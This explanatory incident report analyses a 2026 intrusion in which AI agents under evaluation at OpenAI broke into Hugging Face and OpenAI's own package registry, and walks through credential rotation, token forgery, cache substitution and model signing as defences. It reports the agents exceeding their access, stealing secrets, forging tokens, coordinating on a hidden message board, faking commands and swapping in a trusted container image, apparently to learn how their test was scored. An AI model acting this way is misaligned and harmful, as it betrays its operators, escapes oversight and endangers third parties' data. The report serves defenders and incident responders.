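Hugging Face's systems refused 84 of the agents' operations against its credential store and cluster keys. A log of refusals is some evidence that certain secrets stayed safe, but only if the intruder had no other way to reach them. Hugging Face still replaced a wide range of its credentials.

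### Replacing the signing key

The agents also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Each token lists who its holder is, what the holder can do and when the token expires. A service that receives a token checks its signature with the matching public key, usually without contacting the issuer. With the private key, the agents could create their own tokens with valid signatures.

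The Hub normally protects Larkfield's stored files by checking an engineer's user token before it issues a storage token. Someone who can forge a storage token skips that check. trackr.live cautions that a service may still reject a correctly signed token for other reasons, so the key may not work everywhere.

Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about what the agents read with forged tokens. Delinea, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, says investigators saw the tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. OpenAI's version is more convincing because it is later and more detailed, and because it reflects badly on OpenAI. The file may have come from one of the five datasets on Hugging Face's list. Neither company reports that anyone used a forged token to change stored files, but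 that possibility gave Hugging Face another reason to check its models, datasets and packages for tampering.

Hugging Face replaced the signing key because the issuer has no record of the forged tokens, and blocking the known ones would not have stopped the agents from signing more.

In a routine replacement, the owner avoids disruption by letting the old and new keys overlap:

1. Create a new key pair and publish its public key alongside the old one.
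2. Wait until every service has the new public key.
3. Start signing tokens with the new private key.
4. Remove the old public key after the last token signed with the old key has expired.

During the overlap, services accept tokens signed with either key, including any the thief signs with the stolen private key. Responders therefore have a reason to remove the old public key immediately after a theft, but doing so also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the stolen key. If Larkfield's pipeline is uploading new weights at that moment, the upload may fail, and the software will have to request another storage token. Internal programs that can't request a new token automatically will stop until somebody restarts them.

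Services keep their own copies of the published key list, so some may keep accepting forged tokens after the owner removes the old key. If the owner removes it at 12:00, a service that updates its copy every five minutes will reject forged tokens by 12:05, but one that updates every six hours may accept them until almost 18:00. Responders can shorten this delay by forcing each service to update, if they know which services to contact. According to trackr.live, most organisations have probably never written down these update intervals.

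A forged token works until it expires or the service drops the old signing key. A thief who has that key can set a later expiry date or sign a new token, so the exposure lasts until the slowest service drops the key. Short token lifetimes can end the exposure earlier, according to trackr.live, but this is true only if the thief has copied a token and doesn't have the key.

Delinea is too pessimistic in claiming that detection systems have no way to spot forged tokens because they look the same as real ones. If the issuer logs the serial number of every token it creates, and each service logs those it accepts, any token that appears only in the services' logs is suspect. A forged token may also be used from an unusual network address, and Hugging Face has promised tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

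A company can also keep the private key in a separate system that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over a program with permission to request signatures can still obtain tokens, so trackr.live recommends checking the contents of each request before signing. But once responders withdraw the program's permission, the intruder can't sign more tokens without the key.

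### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face considered it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, so it used language models for the analysis. It first sent material from the attack to commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safety filters blocked many of the requests because they did not distinguish an investigator studying malicious code from an attacker writing it.

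Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). It ran a compressed version on its own servers. The model helped work out how the agents had scrambled their data, decode it, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

People can check some of this work easily, because a correctly decoded file is readable and many of the agents' messages included a checksum, a number used to check whether the contents are intact. Noticing a secret that the model missed is harder. Hugging Face's first notice gives no error rate for the analysis. Replacing credentials beyond the list was a sensible precaution against missed secrets.

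Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says that no attacker data, or credentials it mentioned, left its environment. This can apply only to the analysis with GLM-5.2, because Hugging Face had already sent real attack commands to the commercial providers, which blocked the requests. It does not say whether those requests contained credentials. A responder who tries a hosted model first should remove every secret from the logs, although scrambled ones are easy to miss.

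Hugging Face might have avoided some refusals by arranging special access beforehand. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported in June that both Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes that relaxed the restrictions for approved security professionals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion. Joining earlier would not have unblocked Anthropic's models, but it could have given the investigators another model to use.

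Hugging Face instead advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers before an incident, though it said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Running the model locally keeps the attack data on the defender's servers, whereas a customer approved for special access would still have to send that data to the provider. A company with both options could use the hosted model for material that contains no secrets.

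Smaller organisations may struggle to run a model of this size. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's notice asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for a company without expensive hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers. Larkfield could find out which model it needs by planting 20 fake credentials in an old log, scrambling some of them, and counting how many each model finds.

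## Hugging Face, July 2026: checking models, datasets and code for tampering

Replacing the stolen credentials prevented further use of them but did not undo any changes the agents had already made. The agents had held keys to Hugging Face's storage and source code, along with 14 user tokens with write access, and customers were downloading models throughout. On 16 July, three days after cutting the agents off, Hugging Face announced that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". The claim about images and packages is stronger because Hugging Face compared them with recorded digests.

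### What Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gave more detail. The table combines the notice of 16 July with noze's and Dubach's summaries of the timeline's findings.

| What Hugging Face checked | What it reported | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | None stated in the notice or the timeline's summary |
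| Internal database of the dataset service | The agents read it but never wrote to it, and did not copy it in bulk | Examination of servers, and network flow logs |
| Source repositories | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | Review of the repositories |
| Container images and packages | All match | Comparison with expected digests |

Comparing digests can show whether an image has been altered, even when the logs have gaps. If an image has the same digest today as when Hugging Face built it in June, nobody has changed its bytes since. But an intruder can defeat this check by editing the recorded digest to match an altered image, or by altering the build before the digest is computed, as the Ultralytics intruder did.

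Images built before the intrusion are therefore the easiest to trust. OpenAI reports that the agents found the key to Hugging Face's code-hosting application at 19:32 UTC on 11 July, and their last recovered action came almost 43 hours later. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) dates their access to the source code to 23:08 on 12 July, which would leave 15 hours before that last action. A careful reviewer would use the longer period and rebuild any image built during those 43 hours on a clean machine, using reviewed source code.

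A log search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it depends on what the logs would have recorded. Flow logs list which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not what the data was. If the database held 200 gigabytes and the logs show that at most 300 megabytes went to unfamiliar addresses, then nobody copied the whole database to those addresses, but a few stolen rows could go unnoticed. The agents also sent results out through datasets on Hugging Face, so some stolen data went to an address that the workers probably contact all day. OpenAI says the agents took "bounded" database results, which is compatible with Hugging Face's finding.

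Dubach notes that the finding about database writes covers only the servers that Hugging Face examined. OpenAI counts 41 workers that ran the agents' code, and the agents had also added machines to Hugging Face's private network. If any of these workers or machines could reach the database but were not examined, their writes could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence is better for the main database behind the Hub. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to connect to it. In its first statement in July, OpenAI said that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later specified that this was the dataset service's internal database, so the statements differ mainly because OpenAI wrote before the investigation had established which database it was.

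### Which datasets the agents read

Hugging Face links the five accessed datasets to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI can exploit software flaws. It softened its description of them on 30 July, the day after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted the firmer wording.

OpenAI does not count datasets in its August report. It describes the material that its agents took:

- a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, which an agent encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset
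- the 731-megabyte private file that an agent downloaded with a forged token, also from CyberGym
- a small number of rows from a private dataset, which an agent copied into a public one
- ten rows from a protected dataset for evaluating models.

The archive and the large file fit Hugging Face's description of the five datasets. The rows may fit too, but OpenAI does not name the datasets they came from. So far the two accounts could differ only in wording, since Hugging Face counts datasets and OpenAI describes files and rows.

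OpenAI's list of events says that the agents launched a "full dataset scan" from the outside machine they controlled when a forged token first worked on the storage service, on the morning of 12 July. Neither company has explained what the agents scanned. They may have searched a list of names or the contents of a single dataset. If they tried the token on every private dataset, the storage service should have logged far more than five attempts, and Hugging Face would need to show that the others failed.

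It is also unclear where the five datasets were stored. SOC Prime says they were in the internal database, but the agents obtained the 731-megabyte file with a token for the storage service. A reviewer who searched only the database's records would have missed that download.

Some evidence comes from outside both companies. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the agents' two public drop repositories contained stolen files with their contents largely intact. This confirms that data left Hugging Face's systems but does not show how many datasets it came from.

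OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Forlini, so a point on which they agree may have only one source. Greenblatt and two colleagues from the evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices, but the extent of the compromise was outside their agreed scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

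### A pull request that nobody merged

noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in its source repositories. OpenAI reports that on 13 July its agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered a build. A pull request is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. According to OpenAI, the proposal ended with no merge, release or deployment, and the branch no longer exists.

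Taken literally, these statements conflict. A pull request normally needs a branch with at least one commit that the target branch lacks, so the agents must have made an unauthorised commit somewhere. Hugging Face did not hide the pull request, which noze and Hatagale both describe in their summaries of its timeline. Dubach words the finding more narrowly, saying that no unauthorised commit or workflow change "shipped". The statements then differ mostly in scope, because OpenAI counts every change its agents made, while Hugging Face counts changes that reached its software.

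Timing may also have played a part, because a reviewer who listed the branches after this one was deleted would not have seen it. The code-hosting service's event log should still show that somebody created and deleted it.

OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request and deleted the branch. Hugging Face's engineers may have done it after noticing the change, or the agents may have done it to remove evidence of the change, since noze lists cleanup among their activities that day. If it was the agents, they might have created and deleted other branches too, so a list of existing branches would be poor evidence that they had changed nothing else.

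A build can do harm even if nobody merges the change. OpenAI says the agents used the build to run a network beacon, code that contacts another machine to show that it is running. Hatagale reports that the agents also aimed to read the build machine's own token but did not succeed. Hugging Face later replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, which would have included any stolen build token.

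The Ultralytics intruder exploited a build cache. If Hugging Face's builds share a cache, Hugging Face would also have had to clear it after the agents' build, because a later package built from altered cached files would still match its own digest.

### Two changes to one model

Larkfield's pipeline uploaded new weights to larkfield/triage on Sunday, 5 July. The repository's pointer file records their digest, shortened here to 4c1a. Suppose a thief wants customers to get altered weights, with digest 9e07.

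The thief might use a stolen cloud key to overwrite the stored bytes without making a commit. The pointer still contains 4c1a, but anyone who downloads the file and recomputes its digest gets 9e07. Hugging Face can detect the mismatch without asking Larkfield. It can also run the check automatically on every file it stores, although reading that much data takes time. If the thief has overwritten a block that several models share, all of them will fail the check.

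The thief can instead use the engineer's stolen write token to commit the altered weights at 09:20 on Sunday, 12 July. The new pointer contains the digest 9e07, which matches the download. The commit looks ordinary to Hugging Face because the digests match and the log shows a valid token with permission to make the change, used on the day when Larkfield normally uploads new weights.

Only Larkfield can confirm that its pipeline ran at 06:00 that day and produced a different commit. If it kept no build records and the engineer can't remember making an upload, it may remain unclear whether the commit was legitimate. Hugging Face could look for commits from unfamiliar network addresses, but many pipelines run on rented machines whose addresses change, so this check would also flag many legitimate commits. A signed manifest, which is a list of the files' digests signed by the owner, would expose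 the change if the thief did not have the signing key.

OpenAI's agents had made a commit of this kind before the July intrusion. According to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated experiment found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens on 26 May. At 20:04 UTC, one agent committed a file to a repository associated with a user's account. The first confirmed request to create a repository came 11 minutes later, so the repository probably already existed. The agents also used two accounts to publish Spaces that relayed their internet traffic.

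OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, 44 days after this activity, so a review of commits from the period it covers would not have included the earlier activity. Hugging Face could be right that the July intruders altered nothing, even if a user's repository still contained a file from OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI also reports that in July an agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository to hold stolen data. The public accounts do not establish who owned the repository. OpenAI's report is consistent with Hugging Face's finding if the agents had created the repository themselves, but if it belonged to one of the users whose tokens they had found, they did change a customer's public dataset.

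### A forged token with a real user's name

Now suppose the thief has Hugging Face's signing key and forges a token that names Larkfield's engineer. This example assumes that a service would accept a forged token for making commits, though neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reports one that could do this. The forged token that OpenAI describes could only read from storage.

The commit appears under the engineer's name. The engineer truthfully denies making it, so Larkfield concludes that somebody stole their token and revokes it. But the attacker used a forged token and can sign another at any time. Unless Hugging Face notices that it never issued the forged token, the engineer may get the blame for a careless leak or for the altered weights.

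| What the thief does | Does the download match the recorded digest? | What can reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites stored bytes with a cloud key | No | Recomputing the digest |
| Commits new weights with a stolen token | Yes | Larkfield's own records |
| Commits new weights with a forged token | Yes | Larkfield's own records, or a token missing from Hugging Face's list of issued tokens |

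Forgery also makes it harder to decide which repositories to check. If the thief has 14 user tokens and each can change 30 repositories, Hugging Face has at most 420 repositories to review and can contact their owners. A thief with the signing key can forge a token for any user, so the review has to cover every repository that such a token could change. Contacting all those owners is impractical, so Hugging Face would do better to compare the tokens it accepted with the tokens it issued, if it kept both records.

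### What "no evidence of tampering" supports

Hugging Face said in its notice of 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* restated this as fact, saying that nobody had tampered with any public models, datasets or Spaces. Hugging Face also used firmer wording in the timeline's summary, which Schneier quotes, saying that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were "affected" apart from the five datasets. The summary does not mention any new check of public repositories that would justify this change.

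A clean result is stronger evidence against tampering when the check was more likely to detect it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar intrusions, the intruder altered a public model in 100. A check that detects 90% of such changes would find nothing in 910 cases, and 10 of those, or about 1%, would involve an altered model. A check that detects only 20% would find nothing in 980 cases, and 80 of those, or about 8%, would involve an altered model, which is only slightly below the 10% risk before any check.

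Sampling does not help much on a platform as large as Hugging Face, which hosts about five million models, datasets and applications. If a thief altered ten of them, staff who inspected 50,000 at random would have a 90% chance of missing all ten. A computer can recompute digests for every file, even at this scale, but this does not detect commits made with a stolen token. Hugging Face depends on owners to find such commits and advised them to review their recent activity, so changes to a model may go unnoticed if its owner did not.

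There is still good reason to think the agents left unrelated models alone. Greenblatt and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and altering a company's email classifier would not have helped with that. A campaign to alter public models would also probably have left traces in these records. Responders rarely have such detailed evidence of what an intruder wanted.

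However, the record is missing a small fraction of the agents' activity, and the investigators were not looking for altered models. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, though the known cases were small tests. The agents were also willing to tamper when it served their purpose. OpenAI reports that they stored a different container image under a trusted image's name in its own registry.

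The agents' transcripts also cannot show what other people did. A stranger could have used one of the 14 exposed user tokens, or a credential the agents left in public, to change a model for reasons unrelated to the test.

The public evidence makes widespread tampering by the agents unlikely, but it does not rule out changes to individual repositories that a stolen token could have modified. Hugging Face could reduce that uncertainty by publishing what its checks covered. For example, it could report that it had recomputed the digests of all public files, found no accepted token missing from its records, and asked the owners of 420 exposed repositories to confirm their commits. If the owners of 390 had replied, it could name the other 30 so that anyone who had downloaded from them would know to check their copy.

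## OpenAI, July 2026: a package registry compromised again after repair

Models that OpenAI was evaluating gained administrator access to an internal package registry, a server that supplies software to other machines. Responders shut the registry down on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running the next day. A week later, the models took control of the rebuilt registry through a different flaw.

Most public information about the response comes from OpenAI, which had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its key findings. The independent review by Greenblatt and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs.

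### What a registry stores and why jobs trust it

Programs can download packages and container images from public sites such as PyPI and Docker Hub. A company that runs many jobs often puts its own registry between the jobs and these sites. The registry downloads a package the first time a job requests it and caches a copy for later jobs. OpenAI ran such a registry, JFrog's Artifactory, on its own servers. OpenAI says the registry was meant to let test environments install packages without contacting public sites directly, and to make installation more reliable.

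Jobs normally accept whatever the registry returns for the name they requested, so someone who controls the registry can give altered software to all of them without breaking into PyPI or Docker Hub.

OpenAI had also given many jobs the same registry credential, so a log entry could have come from any of them, as with Hugging Face's old organisation tokens.

### Two compromises and two repairs

| Time (UTC) | Compromise | Event |
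|---|---|---|
| 27 June | First | An alert leads responders to an evaluation, and on-call staff let it continue |
| 5 July | First | Responders take the registry offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6 July, 01:16 | First | The rebuilt registry comes online |
| 7 July | None known | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Second | A separate flaw exposes the registry's signing key |
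| 19 July | Second | Agents use key material left in the cache to create a new administrator credential |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Second | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Second | Responders remove accounts, disable repositories and begin a full rebuild |

OpenAI discovered the extent of the first compromise only after the agents overloaded the registry. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the resulting outage prompted the investigation. An intruder that didn't cause an outage might have kept administrator access for longer.

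OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the rebuild also wiped the messages the agents had been leaving each other on the registry, so preserving the storage was a good decision. OpenAI later dated the agents' first file on the old registry to 20 April, eleven weeks before the shutdown, which it probably could not have done from the rebuilt server alone.

The responders also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the routes to the known flaw and limited the requests agents could make. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt registry failed. But at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the public internet through it.

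The team had fixed the flaw it knew about. In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. If they had known, they might have kept the evaluations off for longer, because the agents had already found several ways around the restrictions.

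JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repair was not enough in this case, because a patch closes a known flaw and the agents found another within a week.

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says OpenAI was negligent not to add monitoring once it knew the agents were targeting the registry. His criticism of the monitoring seems right, whether or not the lapse was negligent. OpenAI lists no new monitoring among the measures it took on 5 and 6 July, and six days passed between the theft of the signing key and the alert that started the second response.

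OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

OpenAI's later timeline corrects SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), which reports that the second takeover of the registry led to the attack on Hugging Face. In that timeline, the agents stole the registry's signing key more than two days after a Hugging Face worker first disclosed its secrets. They had reached the internet through another flaw.

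### A signing key left in the cache

The agents used a key on 19 July that OpenAI says they had stolen from the rebuilt registry on 13 July, so the responders to the first compromise had not overlooked it on 5 July.

After the theft, the agents left the key material in a part of the cache that anyone with access to the registry could read without logging in. The key was encrypted, but the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens were there too. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found all this and made themselves a new administrator token, without needing to exploit the flaw of 13 July again.

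The agents had also copied the key to an outside site, so making every copy useless required replacing the key rather than just deleting these leftovers.

According to JFrog's *Access Tokens*, resetting the private key and certificate that Artifactory uses to sign and check tokens revokes every token the registry has issued. An administrator can keep existing tokens valid by continuing to trust the old certificate, but the forged tokens would then stay valid too.

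Revoking tokens one at a time is a poor substitute. By default, nobody can revoke an Artifactory token with a lifetime of less than six hours, so it works until it expires. Artifactory also doesn't store in its database any token with a lifetime under three hours, so a responder who looked for forgeries by checking the tokens in use against it would flag many legitimate ones.

JFrog's *Manage Keys* recommends replacing the signing key pair when an administrator wants to invalidate all tokens at once. A separate master key encrypts the registry's database, and JFrog has no supported procedure for changing that key. JFrog says the master key does not need to change if an intruder has stolen only tokens. But on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including the registry's master key. The safest remedy is probably a new database with a new master key. OpenAI began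 rebuilding a relational database the next day, though it does not give the master key's exposure as the reason.

### The repairs of 20 July

The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, almost three hours before responders began to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. When a monitoring tool's credentials have been exposed, responders should check its findings against another source, in case the intruder has tampered with the tool.

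During the first hours of 20 July, the responders:

- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created
- disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages
- shut down six groups of containers that the models had started
- blocked the routes the agents had used to run code on the registry and take over the cluster.

OpenAI also reimaged the machines it knew were compromised, replacing everything on their disks with a clean system. It began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed Artifactory from the research environment.

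An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 on 19 July remained usable until responders deleted it at 00:55, about eight hours later. Deleting accounts does not disable a stolen signing key, and OpenAI does not say when it replaced this one. Rebuilding the registry would have made the stolen key useless if the new registry generated a fresh key, but not if somebody restored the old one from a backup.

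### A trusted name for a different image

From 9 July, agents also tried to change what the registry supplied. They got it to fetch a container image from an outside account they controlled and store it under the name of a trusted image for the CyberGym test. A job that requested the trusted image by name could then have received the agents' image instead.

Suppose Larkfield runs a similar registry, which caches an image called python-base:3 from Docker Hub. The good image has the digest a71f. An intruder replaces the cached copy with an altered image, whose digest is e2c8, but doesn't change the image on Docker Hub.

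| What Larkfield does | Result |
|---|---|
| Looks up python-base:3 on Docker Hub | The good image, a71f |
| Requests python-base:3 from its own registry | The altered image, e2c8 |
| Requests a71f from its own registry | The good image or an error |

An engineer who inspects only Docker Hub will conclude that nothing has changed. The name python-base:3 is a tag, and the image returned for a tag depends on the registry.

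The registry cannot choose which image a digest refers to. An image has a manifest, a file that lists the digests of its parts, and the digest of the manifest identifies the whole image. When Larkfield's software requests digest a71f, it can recompute the digests of what it receives and reject anything that differs. As with a commit hash, this does not help if Larkfield first recorded the digest from its own registry after the substitution.

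To check a whole cache, Larkfield can compare the digest stored under each tag with the one on the public site. Some will differ innocently, since a publisher may have moved a tag to a newer image after the registry cached the old one. When digests differ, Larkfield has to look for the cached digest among the publisher's earlier releases. If the publisher never issued it, that is strong evidence that someone substituted the image.

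OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image. It did not say which records it searched, and the agents had administrator access to the registry for part of the period. In early August, the company was still using AI to review more than 7 billion logs from the two incidents, according to SC Media.

According to OpenAI, the image would have run if the evaluation system had created or restarted a container that used it. A responder can easily cause this accidentally by restarting containers before emptying the cache.

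Removing administrator accounts does not prevent this kind of substitution either. According to Lutra Security's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), an ordinary logged-in user could exploit it under certain conditions. JFrog fixed it in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. Upgrading stops further substitutions but may leave an altered image in the cache, so the owner also needs to delete the cached images and fetch them again.

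Artifactory has had similar problems before and since. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-6915* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that could let someone plant false content in the cache, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69106* (2026) describes another, which Oligo Security found. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned that attackers were reportedly exploiting a further flaw in versions before 7.161.20, so a company that had installed 7.161.16 in August had to upgrade again. Requesting images by digest gives some protection against substitutions made through undiscovered flaws.

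### How a request to replace credentials connected the two companies

The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July were in files from the outside account where the agents had stored their images. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two.

That match suggested a single incident but did not prove it, because two unrelated thieves can find the same token in a public place. Hugging Face then reported that the network name of OpenAI's registry and the same outside account had also appeared in its investigation. All three matches would be hard to explain as coincidence.

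Companies can make this comparison without sending each other working credentials. OpenAI could send only a digest of each token it found, and Hugging Face could compare those with the digests of tokens it had revoked. This is safe for long random tokens but risky for short passwords, because someone who gets the digest can try likely passwords until one matches.

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July didn't include any of the network names or accounts the company had seen in the attack, though it may not have identified them all by then. If Hugging Face had named the registry when OpenAI first contacted it on 17 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server and stopped the evaluations two days before agents used the leftover signing key.

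## Signing model files so that changes can be detected

OpenAI's agents stored a different container image under a trusted name, and a job could have detected the switch only if it already had the right digest. People who download models have the same problem. Larkfield can publish digests alongside its files, but a thief who can replace the weights can usually replace the digests too. If Larkfield signs the list of digests, the thief can still replace the list but can't sign the new one as Larkfield.

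The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that works for models of any size or file type and leaves the model's files unchanged.

### Four files and one changed letter

Suppose Larkfield signs the version of larkfield/triage from 5 July. It consists of four files: the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration file and a short script that removes quoted replies from an email before the model reads it. The process has five steps:

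1. The signing software reads every file and computes its SHA-256 digest.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with a private key.
4. Larkfield uploads the manifest and signature together as one extra file in the repository.
5. A customer's software checks the signature, computes new digests from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

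Now suppose an intruder changes one letter in the tokenizer. Larkfield's tokenizer gives the word "urgent" the number 5120, and training has adjusted the weights to treat 5120 as a strong sign of urgency. The intruder changes the entry to "urgemt". The tokenizer now cuts "urgent" into smaller pieces with other numbers, so the model may rate an urgent email as routine. The customer's software finds the following digests, shortened here to four characters:

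| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| Tokenizer | b83d | 17f2 |
| Configuration | 60e9 | 60e9 |
| Script | d25c | d25c |

The weights are identical and the tokenizer is still the same size, but one digest differs, so verification fails. If Larkfield had signed only the weights, verification would have succeeded.

Divyanshu (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a study for HiddenLayer, that such a change can do much more than spoil a rating. Replacing the text of a single tokenizer entry altered the links and commands a model produced, and could add requests to other programs that the user never made. The weights stayed intact, and the attack works even on models in the safetensors format. Further training does not rebuild the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the change also passes into any model derived from the altered one.

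*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found a similar gap when developers signed only part of a release, such as the weights or the packaged programs. An intruder could still change the unsigned templates and metadata. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented that attack.

If each file is signed separately, an intruder could combine July's weights with March's tokenizer, and both signatures would be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection for this reason, and so that customers have only one signature to check.

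The owner can still leave files out of the manifest. By default, the OpenSSF software skips the .github folder and files that belong to Git, according to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. On GitHub, that folder can hold a pipeline's instructions, so a responder can't tell from a valid model signature whether someone changed them.

### A long-lived key or a short-lived certificate

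Larkfield can sign with an ordinary key pair. It keeps the private key, gives customers the public key and uses the same pair for years. It can also get a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to Larkfield. Signing with a key pair works on machines with no internet connection, but a thief who copies the private key can sign files as Larkfield until every customer stops trusting the public key. The OpenSSF software supports hardware devices that hold the private key and make it much harder to copy.

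Sigstore, the service behind PyPI's publication records, lets a company sign files without storing a private key, as its *Security model* describes. Larkfield's software creates a key pair in memory, and an engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links the new public key to the engineer's account. The software signs the manifest, and a public log called Rekor records the signature and the time. Nobody needs the private key again, so the software never writes it to disk.

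A customer can still verify the model a year later, after the certificate has expired, because the log records that Larkfield signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore doesn't need to revoke these certificates, since a thief has very little time to use a stolen key.

The thief can instead steal the engineer's account and request a new certificate. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that somebody logged in with a particular identity at a particular time, but not that this person had any right to the account. An automated pipeline can also log in under its own identity, so anyone who can change its instructions may be able to sign as Larkfield.

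### Four intruders

Whether signing reveals a change depends on what the intruder controls. The table assumes that Larkfield signs with Sigstore and that customers require a signature from Larkfield's identity.

| What the intruder controls | Verification of the altered model | What the public log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Fails | Nothing, because the intruder did not sign anything |
| Larkfield's upload token | Fails | Nothing under Larkfield's identity |
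| Larkfield's signing identity | Succeeds | An entry that Larkfield did not expect |
| The training pipeline, before signing | Succeeds | An entry that looks normal |

An intruder who controls storage can't make an altered file match the manifest but can delete the signature. If the customer's software only warns about a missing signature and loads the model anyway, deleting the signature works as well as forging it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a check for KServe, a platform that runs models. The check blocks a model from starting if its signature is missing or the verification software crashes. An intruder could then stop the model from starting by deleting its signature, a risk Kliukovkin accepts for the sake of safety.

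The intruder could also put back an old version. If Larkfield's March model had a serious flaw that Larkfield fixed in April, the March files still have a valid signature. To catch this, the customer's software has to check which version it received as well as who signed it. Kliukovkin's design checks the model's name and, where possible, its version, but leaves open how to tell whether a version is out of date.

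Signing helps most against a stolen upload token, because the thief can commit altered files but can't produce Larkfield's signature for the new manifest. The thief could sign with a different identity and hope that customers accept any valid signature. Sigstore's *model_signing* explains that the software has no default signer, so customers have to specify whose signature they expect. They should not copy that identity from the model's page, because the thief can edit the page with the same token. IBM publishes the identity for its Granite models on its own website, which a thief with only an upload token could not change.

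An intruder with Larkfield's signing identity can create a signature that passes every check, much as the agents in July could sign identity tokens with Hugging Face's key. But signing with Sigstore adds an entry to the public log that nobody can remove unnoticed. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a program that monitors the log and alerts owners when someone uses their identity. The log does not block the signature, so customers may download the altered model before Larkfield reads the alert.

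Larkfield also has to set up the monitor itself. Purdue University watches the log too, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, but it checks that nobody has removed or rewritten entries. It cannot know which signatures Larkfield intended to make. Sigstore's threat model lists only one type of log entry in which the monitor can match identities, and model signatures may use another, so Larkfield should test its monitor by signing a harmless file at an unusual time and checking that an alert arrives.

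If an intruder alters the model before Larkfield signs it, Larkfield signs the altered files, as Ultralytics' own release workflow did in 2024. The monitor gives no useful warning because the log entry appears at the usual time under the usual identity.

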